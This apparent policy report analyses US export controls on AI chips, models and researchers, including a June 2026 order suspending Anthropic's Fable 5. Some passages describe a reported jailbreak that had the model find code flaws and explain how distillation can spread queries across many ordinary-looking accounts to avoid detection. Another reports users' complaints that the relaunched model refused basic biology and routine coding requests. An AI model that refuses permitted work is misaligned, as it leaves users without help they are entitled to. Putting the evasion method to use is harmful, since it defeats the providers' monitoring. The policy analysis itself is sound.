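US allies have no power as broad as the foreign direct product rule. Their controls mainly cover goods that leave their own territory. The Dutch government can stop ASML from shipping a machine to Shanghai, but it has no general authority over chips made elsewhere with ASML machines. South Korea's chokepoint is closed to China largely because US law applies to goods made in Korean factories.

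The gaps between the national lists affect what China can buy. Stacking layers of silicon requires tools that etch deep vertical holes for the wiring. According to Epoch AI, China needs a license to buy such a tool from the American company Lam Research but not from Japan's Tokyo Electron. The American firm loses the sale and China still gets its equipment, as happened with Cyril Bath's metal presses in 1976.

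Bonding machines could matter more in the long run. Huawei plans to make up for poor lithography by stacking processor layers, and it aims to sell the first AI chip built this way in 2030. The best machines for bonding the layers come from Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria, and neither company needs a license to sell them to China. American rules don't cover the equivalent American machines either, so allies are not solely responsible for the gap in controls. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, which gives an idea of how much business the United States would be asking the Dutch to give up.

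#### What has American pressure cost them?

The clearest case is Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule would have restricted Nexperia too. On September 30, 2025, the day BIS published the rule, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of the company's major decisions. It said it was acting because of bad management, not on American orders, although court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch that the Chinese chief executive would probably have to go. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Carmakers ran short of the cheap chips, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. The Dutch suspended their order in November, after the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, which had caused much of the dispute.

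South Korea is exposed to the controls because Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China that need American equipment. In 2025 BIS replaced the companies' standing permission to import it with one-year approvals. The factories can keep operating, but the companies now have to invest billions without knowing whether they can buy equipment the following year.

China has also used its export controls against Japan. In February 2026 it put 20 Japanese entities, including Subaru, on a watch list and restricted exports to others. Its stated reason was Japan's military build-up, so these measures can't be counted as a consequence of the chip controls. But they do show Japan how China might respond to further cooperation with the US.

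The United States has also weakened its case for allied controls. A Dutch minister asked to restrict Besi could point out that BIS approved 879,000 advanced chips for China in the first half of 2026, and that the United States stopped applying the Affiliates Rule when American manufacturers ran short of magnets.

### Are the controls binding more tightly?

The controls are constraining Chinese chipmakers, at least for now. Until 2026 Huawei could draw on foreign wafers and memory obtained before the rules closed those routes, but these stocks are nearly gone. Rising prices and the willingness of CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, to discard most of what it makes are signs of a real shortage. Even smuggling would not solve the problem. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, at a cost of more than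 $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

The pressure should ease toward the end of the decade as Chinese memory production grows. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would still make about seven times as much, even if its output stopped growing in 2028. But Huawei's production in that year alone would be four to six times all the computing power that Chinese companies have today, by ChinaTalk's count. The US could therefore keep its lead long after export controls have failed to deny China large amounts of computing power.

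China's countermeasures work faster than its substitutes. They don't give China any more chips, but they give the US more to lose from each new rule, and they have already kept the Affiliates Rule out of force for more than a year. According to Tao, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said in late November that the government would tighten chip controls if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China. Any tightening would come when the mineral truce is about to expire and allies still remember the Nexperia dispute.

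## Can access to AI models be controlled?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every user within hours. Cutting off only foreigners is much harder, and nobody can take back a model whose weights are already public. The United States has tried to control models twice. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put model weights on the Commerce Control List, but it never enforced the entry. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting two models that customers were already using.

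### A control that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights, 4E091, covered every value a model learned in training if that training used at least 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning counted toward that total, but collecting the data did not (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, 2025).

An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a training run gets 40 percent of that in practice, the threshold works out as:

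10^26 ÷ (990 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 250 billion seconds, or 2.9 million days on one chip

A cluster of 30,000 H100s would therefore reach the threshold in a little over three months. The 760 or so H100s that a data center may now rent to Chinese companies without a license would take more than ten years.

BIS required a license to send such weights to any country, with exceptions for companies from close partners. It also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips. But it exempted open-weight models, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). A company that needed a license to send a model to one customer in Brazil could legally post the same file online for anyone to download. The exemption has some logic, because BIS had no practical way to contain a file after publication, and a company that makes its money by selling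 access to its model has little reason to give the weights away.

The rule also left ordinary use alone, since 4E091 controlled a model's file but not its answers. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) let approved data centers abroad offer models through an application programming interface (API), which programs use to send prompts and get answers. BIS would have restricted this only if it put equivalent limits on computing inside the United States.

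In May 2025 the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule but did not repeal it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce should have submitted its decision not to enforce it to Congress. When the government moved against Anthropic a month later, the regulations still contained 4E091, a classification for model weights that officials had promised to ignore. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips.

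### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic had been cautious with these models at first. In April 2026 it gave a version called Mythos Preview only to selected partners, such as companies that maintain critical infrastructure, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to customers worldwide. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, but Anthropic lifted some safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered it to fewer customers.

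Researchers at Amazon then found what officials took to be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it. Officials feared that hackers could use Fable to attack computer systems. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that they first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, citing an official who spoke to Axios.

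The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a license before any foreign national, meaning anyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident, could use either model, whether inside or outside the United States. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The script got a normal reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error message recommending an older model at 9:59.

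#### Why did Americans lose access too?

The order took effect immediately, but Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An email address and a credit card don't show a customer's nationality. Users at business customers are even harder to check, because they often reach a model through coding tools, sales software or automated agents. Greenberg Traurig warned that even indirect use by a foreign employee could count as an export. An American bank could have broken the rules if a single Indian engineer on a work visa used software that sent a request to Fable.

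Reddie suggests that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It certainly made Americans feel the burden of an order aimed at foreigners. But when Commerce began to relax the order two weeks later, it specifically exempted the foreign employees of the American organizations whose access it was restoring. The exemption supports Anthropic's explanation, since few large customers could have used the models lawfully without it.

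#### Is an answer from a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which BIS had also used against Nvidia's H20 chip. The letter relied on § 744.22 of the regulations, which covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order nevertheless applied to people from every country, and that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses concerned it. Commerce also cited a provision of the 2018 export control act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

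Even if Commerce could control the models, it had to show that using one counts as an export. The deemed export rule applies when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

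The government could reply that access amounts to release because a user can distill the model by training another on its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, even though an engineer can work backward from it to source code with a lot of effort. The comparison is good, but it is weaker if distilling a model is much easier than reconstructing a program.

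The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. That argument might cover some answers about weapons, but Commerce restricted the models as a whole. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

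Anthropic might also have used an exception for software that its maker has widely distributed. But it could hardly argue both that its customers never receive the model and that it has already distributed the model to them.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the government lifted it. Congress could give Commerce a firmer legal basis by passing the Remote Access Security Act, the pending bill that would cover foreigners' use of a controlled item over a network. BIS would probably have to put models back on the control list before the act could apply to them.

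#### The government's case

Export controls have always covered software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and a model that can find flaws in other people's software has obvious military uses. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the argument that officials who believe foreigners can unlock such abilities should stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterward. If they are wrong, customers lose a service for a while, but if they wait and the danger is real, they may be unable to undo the harm. Hoefer (2026) likewise writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated."

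Officials may also have worried about a China-linked group that, according to one report, had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. If true, this would make the order much easier to defend, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic denied that the government had ever raised the issue.

#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of the supposed jailbreak, which consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If Anthropic was right, a hacker who lost access to Fable could have switched to GPT-5.5.

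Anthropic conceded that Fable's safeguards were imperfect. It expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but no tester had found one in thousands of hours. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part in those tests before the release. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall.

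Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted it to come from a statute with clear and public procedures. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by outside experts, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake and ran the comparison with GPT-5.5 itself, but it has some outside support. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and concluded that the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

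The two sides were applying different tests. Hoefer distinguishes between testing whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do and testing whether it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 matters only under the first test, where it is a strong defense. The first test is better for an export control because withholding something a rival can get elsewhere achieves little. It is also harder for officials to apply, because they have to know what dozens of other models can do. A suspension of a few days while they found out would have been reasonable, but eighteen days is harder to justify when they could have tried the same prompts on other models.

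### What did the government get in return?

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is striking because the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models earlier that month.

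Anthropic added safeguards that pass some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. After the relaunch, users complained that Fable was refusing basic biology questions and that more coding tasks were off limits, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding requests would go to the weaker model and promised to get better at recognizing legitimate requests.

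The company also agreed to let federal agencies test new models before release. It would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). These commitments could be more valuable than the new safeguards because they apply to future models. But the government had already helped test Fable before its release, so part of what it gained was a promise of something it was already getting.

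#### What was asked of OpenAI?

The government required a preview of the capabilities of three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family before their wider release in July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) goes further, saying that the administration extended its restrictions to GPT-5.6. Both could be true if OpenAI had to hold back the public release during the preview. Neither account mentions a license requirement like Anthropic's.

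A required preview is hard to reconcile with the executive order of early June, which set up a voluntary system of pre-release review. But after what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as mandatory.

### How did customers and foreign developers react?

Lawyers told business customers to find out which of their tools used Fable or Mythos and to have a substitute ready. In India, Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, took the shutdown as proof that countries need AI systems under their own control. The French law professor Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, disagreed with Europeans who saw the shutdown as a weapon against allies, arguing that it might reflect a real security concern or a disproportionate response. Christakis is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost access too. But a hospital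 or bank that depends on a model needs it to keep working, whatever Washington's reasons for switching it off.

Foreign developers saw an opportunity to promote their own models. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and advertised it as accessible across borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser regard all three announcements as responses to the order. At least Sakana's advertising surely was, but training a competitive model takes much longer than a day or two, so the order could have changed little more than the timing of the announcements.

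Chinese models were already widely used in the market these companies were selling into. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send prompts to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are both built on China's Qwen models.

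The 61 percent figure overstates how popular Chinese models are. It covers only the top models on one service, whose users can easily switch to whatever is cheapest, and excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Nearly all of the growth came before the June order, so price and quality must explain most of that growth.

American companies have helped open-weight models spread too. Some host DeepSeek's models, and Palantir, an American defense contractor, responded to the Fable shutdown by advising customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate". Palantir did not specifically recommend Chinese models, but many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

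All this makes it harder to get the world to use American AI, a goal that administrations of both parties have shared. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which introduced the Diffusion Rule under President Biden, called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Customers who fear another shutdown have a reason to choose other suppliers, even if they would rather use an American model.

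### How a rival can get a model's abilities

Models and chips have almost opposite weaknesses as objects of control:

| | AI chip | Model on its maker's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | the price of another chip | almost nothing, for anyone who has the weights | almost nothing |
| Can the supplier cut off a user? | not after delivery | yes, within hours | no |
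| How a rival gets it | purchase, smuggling or rental | distillation or theft | a legal download |

A hosted model is easier to control than a chip as long as the weights stay secret. Commerce could shut off Fable in an evening, while officials have spent two years trying to find out where Megaspeed's chips went.

#### Distillation

To distill a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The developer does not need the original model's weights, but does need a reasonably good model to start from. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities at a fraction of the cost of discovering how to produce them.

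Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign labs, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities by systematically questioning them, according to the Harvard Law Review. Such copying could explain why the gap between Chinese and American models is small, but so could smuggled chips and good research. The accusation also serves Anthropic's interests, since attributing its rivals' success to copying makes its own lead look larger.

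Companies can limit how many questions a customer asks, check who their customers are, and close suspicious accounts. But someone who asks 1,000 questions a day from each of 1,000 accounts still collects a million answers daily, and each account looks like an ordinary busy customer. To stop this, the company has to notice that the accounts are coordinated.

Restricting access by nationality would help only a little against distillation. A Chinese lab that already opens accounts through false names or middlemen could use an American name or middleman, or buy the model's answers from a company with lawful access. Distillation is therefore a stronger reason to monitor how customers use a model than to check their nationality.

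#### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. To guard against this, the Diffusion Rule required operators of approved data centers abroad to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organization used, vet their staff, and either post guards or install intrusion alarms.

The most interesting requirement limited how fast data could leave. If an interface could send out enough data to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed API. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or a trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so:

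1 trillion bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

A chatbot produces perhaps 300 bytes of text per second, so about 200 people chatting at once would exceed that rate. Practically every commercial service would have needed the restricted kind of API. The aim was sensible, because a hacker who breaks into a server still has to get an enormous file out, and a cap on outgoing data makes that slow and easier to notice.

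But an export rule was a poor way to impose these precautions. American companies typically keep their best models on servers in the United States, as Reddie notes, and a spy would look for them there. The special requirements for weights ended when BIS removed 4E091 without adding a new control on weights.

### Government orders and companies' own restrictions

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April achieved much of what Commerce later attempted with its order, and more smoothly. Nobody lost a service they relied on, because the company chose its customers before the release. It chose them by what they did, not by nationality, so a foreign engineer at an American power company posed no special legal problem. Commerce took much the same approach when it drew up its own list of trusted organizations in June.

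Unlike a permanent ban, a restricted release also lets people who defend computer systems repair flaws before attackers get a similar tool. Mythos Preview came out about two months before Fable, which is a useful head start but not a long one. A company cannot extend that head start much beyond the few months by which Chinese models trail American ones.

Leaving this to companies is risky because they lose money by being careful. A company may hold back a dangerous model in April and release it in June because a competitor has something similar, even if the defenders have not finished. Reddie observes that governments are asking firms to protect national security and compete in the market at the same time. A company can also exclude customers for its own reasons, without outside approval.

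Government orders can overcome the first problem only if they apply to every company with a comparable model. The June letter named two models from one company, though supporters of the administration could argue that it had to start somewhere and had no general rule to use. The CEPA think tank objects that the government disabled a model it had already reviewed, within a day of another company's complaint and while the government was in litigation with Anthropic over a separate matter. Even if the security concern was genuine, other developers could not learn from the order how to avoid a similar one.

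The White House finished its voluntary review framework in August but did not plan to publish it. The framework apparently does not cover open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told AI companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

The exemption leaves out the models for which early review matters most. If testers miss a danger in a hosted model, the company can withdraw it or add safeguards later, as Anthropic did with Fable. With an open-weight model, the only chance to act is before the release. Adding American open-weight models to the framework would give officials that chance, though it would not affect the next release from Z.ai or Alibaba. The exemption is understandable if the administration wants American open-weight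 models to compete with Chinese ones, since a review could slow them down.

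## Can skilled people and know-how be controlled?

The United States can keep a particular engineer away from a particular design and order its own citizens out of a Chinese chip plant, but it cannot stop China from training researchers at home. Controls on people can also damage the country that imposes them. Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023, according to a count by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

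Governments care about skilled people because they have tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by doing that can't be fully written down. A paper may describe a model's design but leave out what the engineers did when a training run on thousands of chips began to fail. An engineer who was there can take that experience to their next job.

### Deemed exports and published research

Under the deemed export rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States is treated as exporting it to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, according to BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*. Sharing it with an engineer who grew up in Beijing and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as an export to Canada.

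The rule has a large exemption for open science, set out in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. It covers results that researchers intend to publish, in fields where publication is normal, if they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford can help invent a training method without a license as long as the group is free to publish it. The exemption no longer applies once a company decides to keep a result secret, as the leading AI labs often do.

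Sharing even a secret method generally requires a license only if the control list covers it, and the list has had no general entry for ways of training a language model. The closest entry, 4E091, covered finished weights and is no longer on the list. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that it also exempted permanent employees of companies from trusted countries. Operating a controlled machine doesn't count as receiving the technology behind it either. BIS gives the example of a foreigner using laboratory equipment, and the same reasoning should apply to a Chinese student who trains models on H100s in California.

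Chip technology is on the list, but BIS chose not to apply the rule to much of it. Since the first AI chip rule of October 7, 2022, American companies have needed no license to share certain advanced chip and chipmaking technology with Chinese nationals in the United States. The agencies reasoned that licensing would slow American firms, and that those firms already had good reason to guard their secrets. The Commerce Department's inspector general did not object to the exclusion, but found that BIS had no program to check whether the companies' safeguards worked, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

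Deemed export licensing can stop a company from casually sharing listed technology, and it gives prosecutors grounds to charge violators. It does little to control general skill in building AI. An engineer who lawfully learned a controlled process would need permission to pass it on in China, but officials cannot inspect what the engineer remembers.

### Americans in Chinese chip plants

The October 2022 rule also restricted what "US persons" could do for China's chip industry. The term covers American companies, citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, as well as anyone in the United States. US persons needed a license to support the development or production of chips at Chinese plants that made advanced ones, such as processors at 16 or 14 nanometers and below or flash memory with at least 128 layers. This applied even if they handled nothing made in America. It also applied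 to Chinese citizens with green cards working in China, although the deemed export rule exempts green card holders in the United States.

Within days, American toolmakers withdrew staff from YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. YMTC reportedly asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Such executives could keep their jobs if they gave up their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC after two decades in Silicon Valley, had been an American citizen, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese.

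The plants kept running without their American staff. SMIC was making 7-nanometer processors within a year, and by early 2025 YMTC was selling flash memory with about 270 layers, more than twice the limit. Nobody knows how much losing those staff slowed the companies, because BIS also restricted equipment in the same rule and put YMTC on the Entity List two months later. The loss of visiting service engineers probably hurt most at the start, before local staff learned to maintain the machines.

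The rule also doesn't cover foreigners outside the United States, such as Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who worked for TSMC and then Samsung before leading SMIC's work on advanced processes. In October 2023 BIS narrowed the rule by exempting Americans employed by companies from the United States and close partner countries. After that, it applied mainly to Americans working for Chinese firms, a group that had already shrunk.

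### Visas and exit bans

Visa rules can keep people from learning American methods. In May 2020 President Trump suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military, and the Biden administration kept the policy. Visa delays affected many others. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes students who waited so long for visa renewals that they could not be sure of finishing their degrees. Universities have become wary too. The Economist reports that in 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China.

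A student refused an American visa can still go to Tsinghua or Toronto. CSET found that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. At that rate, turning away ten students denies American training to one who would soon have gone home, but the United States also loses nine who would have stayed. Refusing visas makes more sense for the few applicants with real military ties.

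Since early 2026, China has reportedly restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September, officials began telling some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children also needed permission for even a short trip. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) attributes this to unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg. Officials had become more worried after Meta bought the AI startup Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo.

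Published rules now back up these informal limits. Under regulations in force since September 15, 2026, China can bar citizens from leaving if they violate its rules on technology imports and exports. It can also bar those who break the law abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who says outsiders will learn only from actual cases how broadly China applies the rules.

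Exit bans can keep a famous founder in China and make it harder for an American company to hire away a whole team. They don't directly affect Chinese researchers already abroad, who may now hesitate to go home, even for a visit. Bloomberg also suggests that ambitious people will leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop.

### Qian Xuesen

The United States once used an exit ban of its own. Qian Xuesen came from China in 1935, studied at Caltech, and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He advised the US military during the Second World War and applied for citizenship in 1949. In 1950 the government accused him of having been a Communist and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but would not let him go,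 because of what he knew about rockets. He spent five years largely confined to the Los Angeles area, until the government let him leave in 1955 during talks over American prisoners in China.

Holding Qian for those five years was a control aimed at delay. American officials expected his secret knowledge to go out of date, and much of it presumably did. But he kept teaching and in 1954 published a textbook on control engineering. He returned to China still able to organize research, and in 1956 became the first head of its missile research academy. China tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched a satellite in 1970.

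Qian's case is good evidence that a government can hand a rival an exceptional scientist by driving him out. His biographer Iris Chang found no solid evidence that he had been a spy. China might still have had missiles without him, since the Soviet Union supplied missiles, drawings and engineers until 1960, and the first missile China built was a copy of a Soviet one. His case also doesn't show what usually happens to scientists under suspicion, since people remember him because his career was so unusual. China had very few people who could run a missile program in 1955, but it has thousands of capable AI researchers today, so losing one to China would usually matter less than losing Qian did.

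### Where AI researchers train and work

The best public data on where AI researchers work come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) traced the careers of a sample of authors from the 2019 and 2022 conferences, using the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to origin. The Economist applied the same method to almost 4,000 authors from the December 2025 conference. The table combines these results with figures from Sheehan and Zhuang and from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

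| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in China, among those with a first degree from China | 37% | 58% | 68% |
| First degree from China, among those at US institutions | 27% | 38% | 35% |

Multiplying the first row by the fourth gives the share of all authors who were educated in China and work there, which rose from about 11 percent (0.29 × 0.37) to 34 percent (0.50 × 0.68). The share who were educated in China but work elsewhere barely changed, from 18 percent to 16 percent. China gained mostly by producing far more researchers who stayed, and much less by bringing back those who had left. American rules on deemed exports and visas don't affect researchers who never come to the United States.

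The table probably understates America's share of the best people, because Chinese academics often need papers at the conference to win promotion, while the leading American labs are publishing less of their work. Those labs also employ many researchers from China. Half the staff on a leaked list for Meta's superintelligence lab came from China, and The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, a group that included marketing and design staff, had a Chinese degree.

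Established Chinese-origin researchers have mostly stayed in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 of them working there in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the country, 10 had gone to Chinese institutions and 3 were elsewhere. One of the 10 was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot, the company behind Kimi. Even a few returnees can matter a great deal if they start companies like Moonshot.

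### Who built DeepSeek's models?

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five major papers. More than half of those they could trace had never studied or worked outside China. Only 24 percent had any American ties, and most of that group had spent just one year in the United States.

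In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering seven of the company's papers and their 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations are known, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Even if the 85 with unknown affiliations had all worked abroad, the share would be 41 percent. The company's core is more mixed, since only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had recorded careers entirely at Chinese institutions.

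The update also found that 70 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, but a sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers will naturally include many people who went there. Sheehan and Zhuang, whose result seems to show the opposite, started with people in America, so theirs is the better estimate of how many leave America. DeepSeek's authors are better evidence on whether a Chinese company needs American-trained staff at all. Such a company evidently needs far fewer than American officials might have hoped, although the 80 DeepSeek authors with American experience are the most cited group.

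### Foreign staff after the June 2026 order

The June 2026 order against Anthropic applied controls on people to a leading AI lab by cutting off access for the company's foreign employees as well as its customers. The employees regained access two weeks later, too soon for the order to show up in hiring figures, but the order revived fears of a wider crackdown. According to reporting in The Information cited by Just Security, officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at all American labs from the most advanced models, and gave up on including this in an executive order only after companies objected. A week before the order against Anthropic, a presidential memorandum had instead offered AI companies help with vetting their staff.

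Just Security proposes that labs match the vetting to the job. Most employees would only have their legal status verified and their names checked against government lists. Officials or employers would also look into the foreign contacts of people who test unreleased models, and would do so more thoroughly for the few who could copy the weights. The lab would log employees' prompts and the model's answers, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. One obstacle is a California law that lets job candidates request a copy of certain background reports, which is a problem when the report is about possible spying.

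Licensing would remain difficult for Chinese nationals. They have no license exception like those for citizens of partner countries, so each would need a separate application before receiving controlled technology. The State Department's policy is to refuse such applications for weapons data under ITAR. A lab might therefore have to keep Chinese nationals out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, though they could do most other work.

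### Spies and immigrants

The security case for controlling people and know-how rests partly on prosecutions. Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to a personal account while setting up a company in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The Cipher Brief's *America’s Research Labs Are Wide Open to Espionage*, an opinion column, argues that there are too many foreign researchers for traditional screening to handle. An August 2026 White House strategy calls for automated vetting of federally funded research proposals and continuous monitoring of projects, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026).

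A ban on Chinese staff would have been a poor way to prevent Ding's theft. Google could have caught the copying by monitoring where its files went, which would also catch an American thief. John Walker, whose spy ring told Moscow that the US Navy could hear Soviet submarines, was an American with a security clearance. Broad suspicion has also led to weak prosecutions. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers collapsed, and that 42 percent of academics of Chinese descent in a 2021 survey felt racially profiled by the US government.

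Those 87 researchers stayed through the visa delays, the prosecutions and a pandemic, which suggests that such treatment drives people away less easily than defenders of immigration sometimes claim. The effect on people who have not yet come to the United States is more worrying, but it is harder to measure because Chinese universities and companies were improving at the same time. A student who stays in Beijing may be avoiding American officials or may have a good offer. China's recruitment programs pay returning researchers more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year and help with housing.

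The two sides are often talking about different kinds of knowledge. Someone can take secret files and model weights in an afternoon, so strict limits on who can copy them are worth some inconvenience. Tacit knowledge spreads only when the person who has it moves or teaches someone else, and the most reliable way to keep it from a Chinese lab is to employ that person. A rule that pushes foreign researchers out of American labs to protect files would give up the tacit knowledge those researchers have.

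## Why might regulators be unprepared?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has too few investigators and chip experts, and a bigger budget could largely fix that. But more money would not have prevented some of the agency's most damaging recent failures. Officials reportedly held license applications while they waited for policy decisions. They left exporters unsure for a year whether an important chip rule still applied, and they stopped adding companies to the Entity List for at least nine months.

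### Staff and skills

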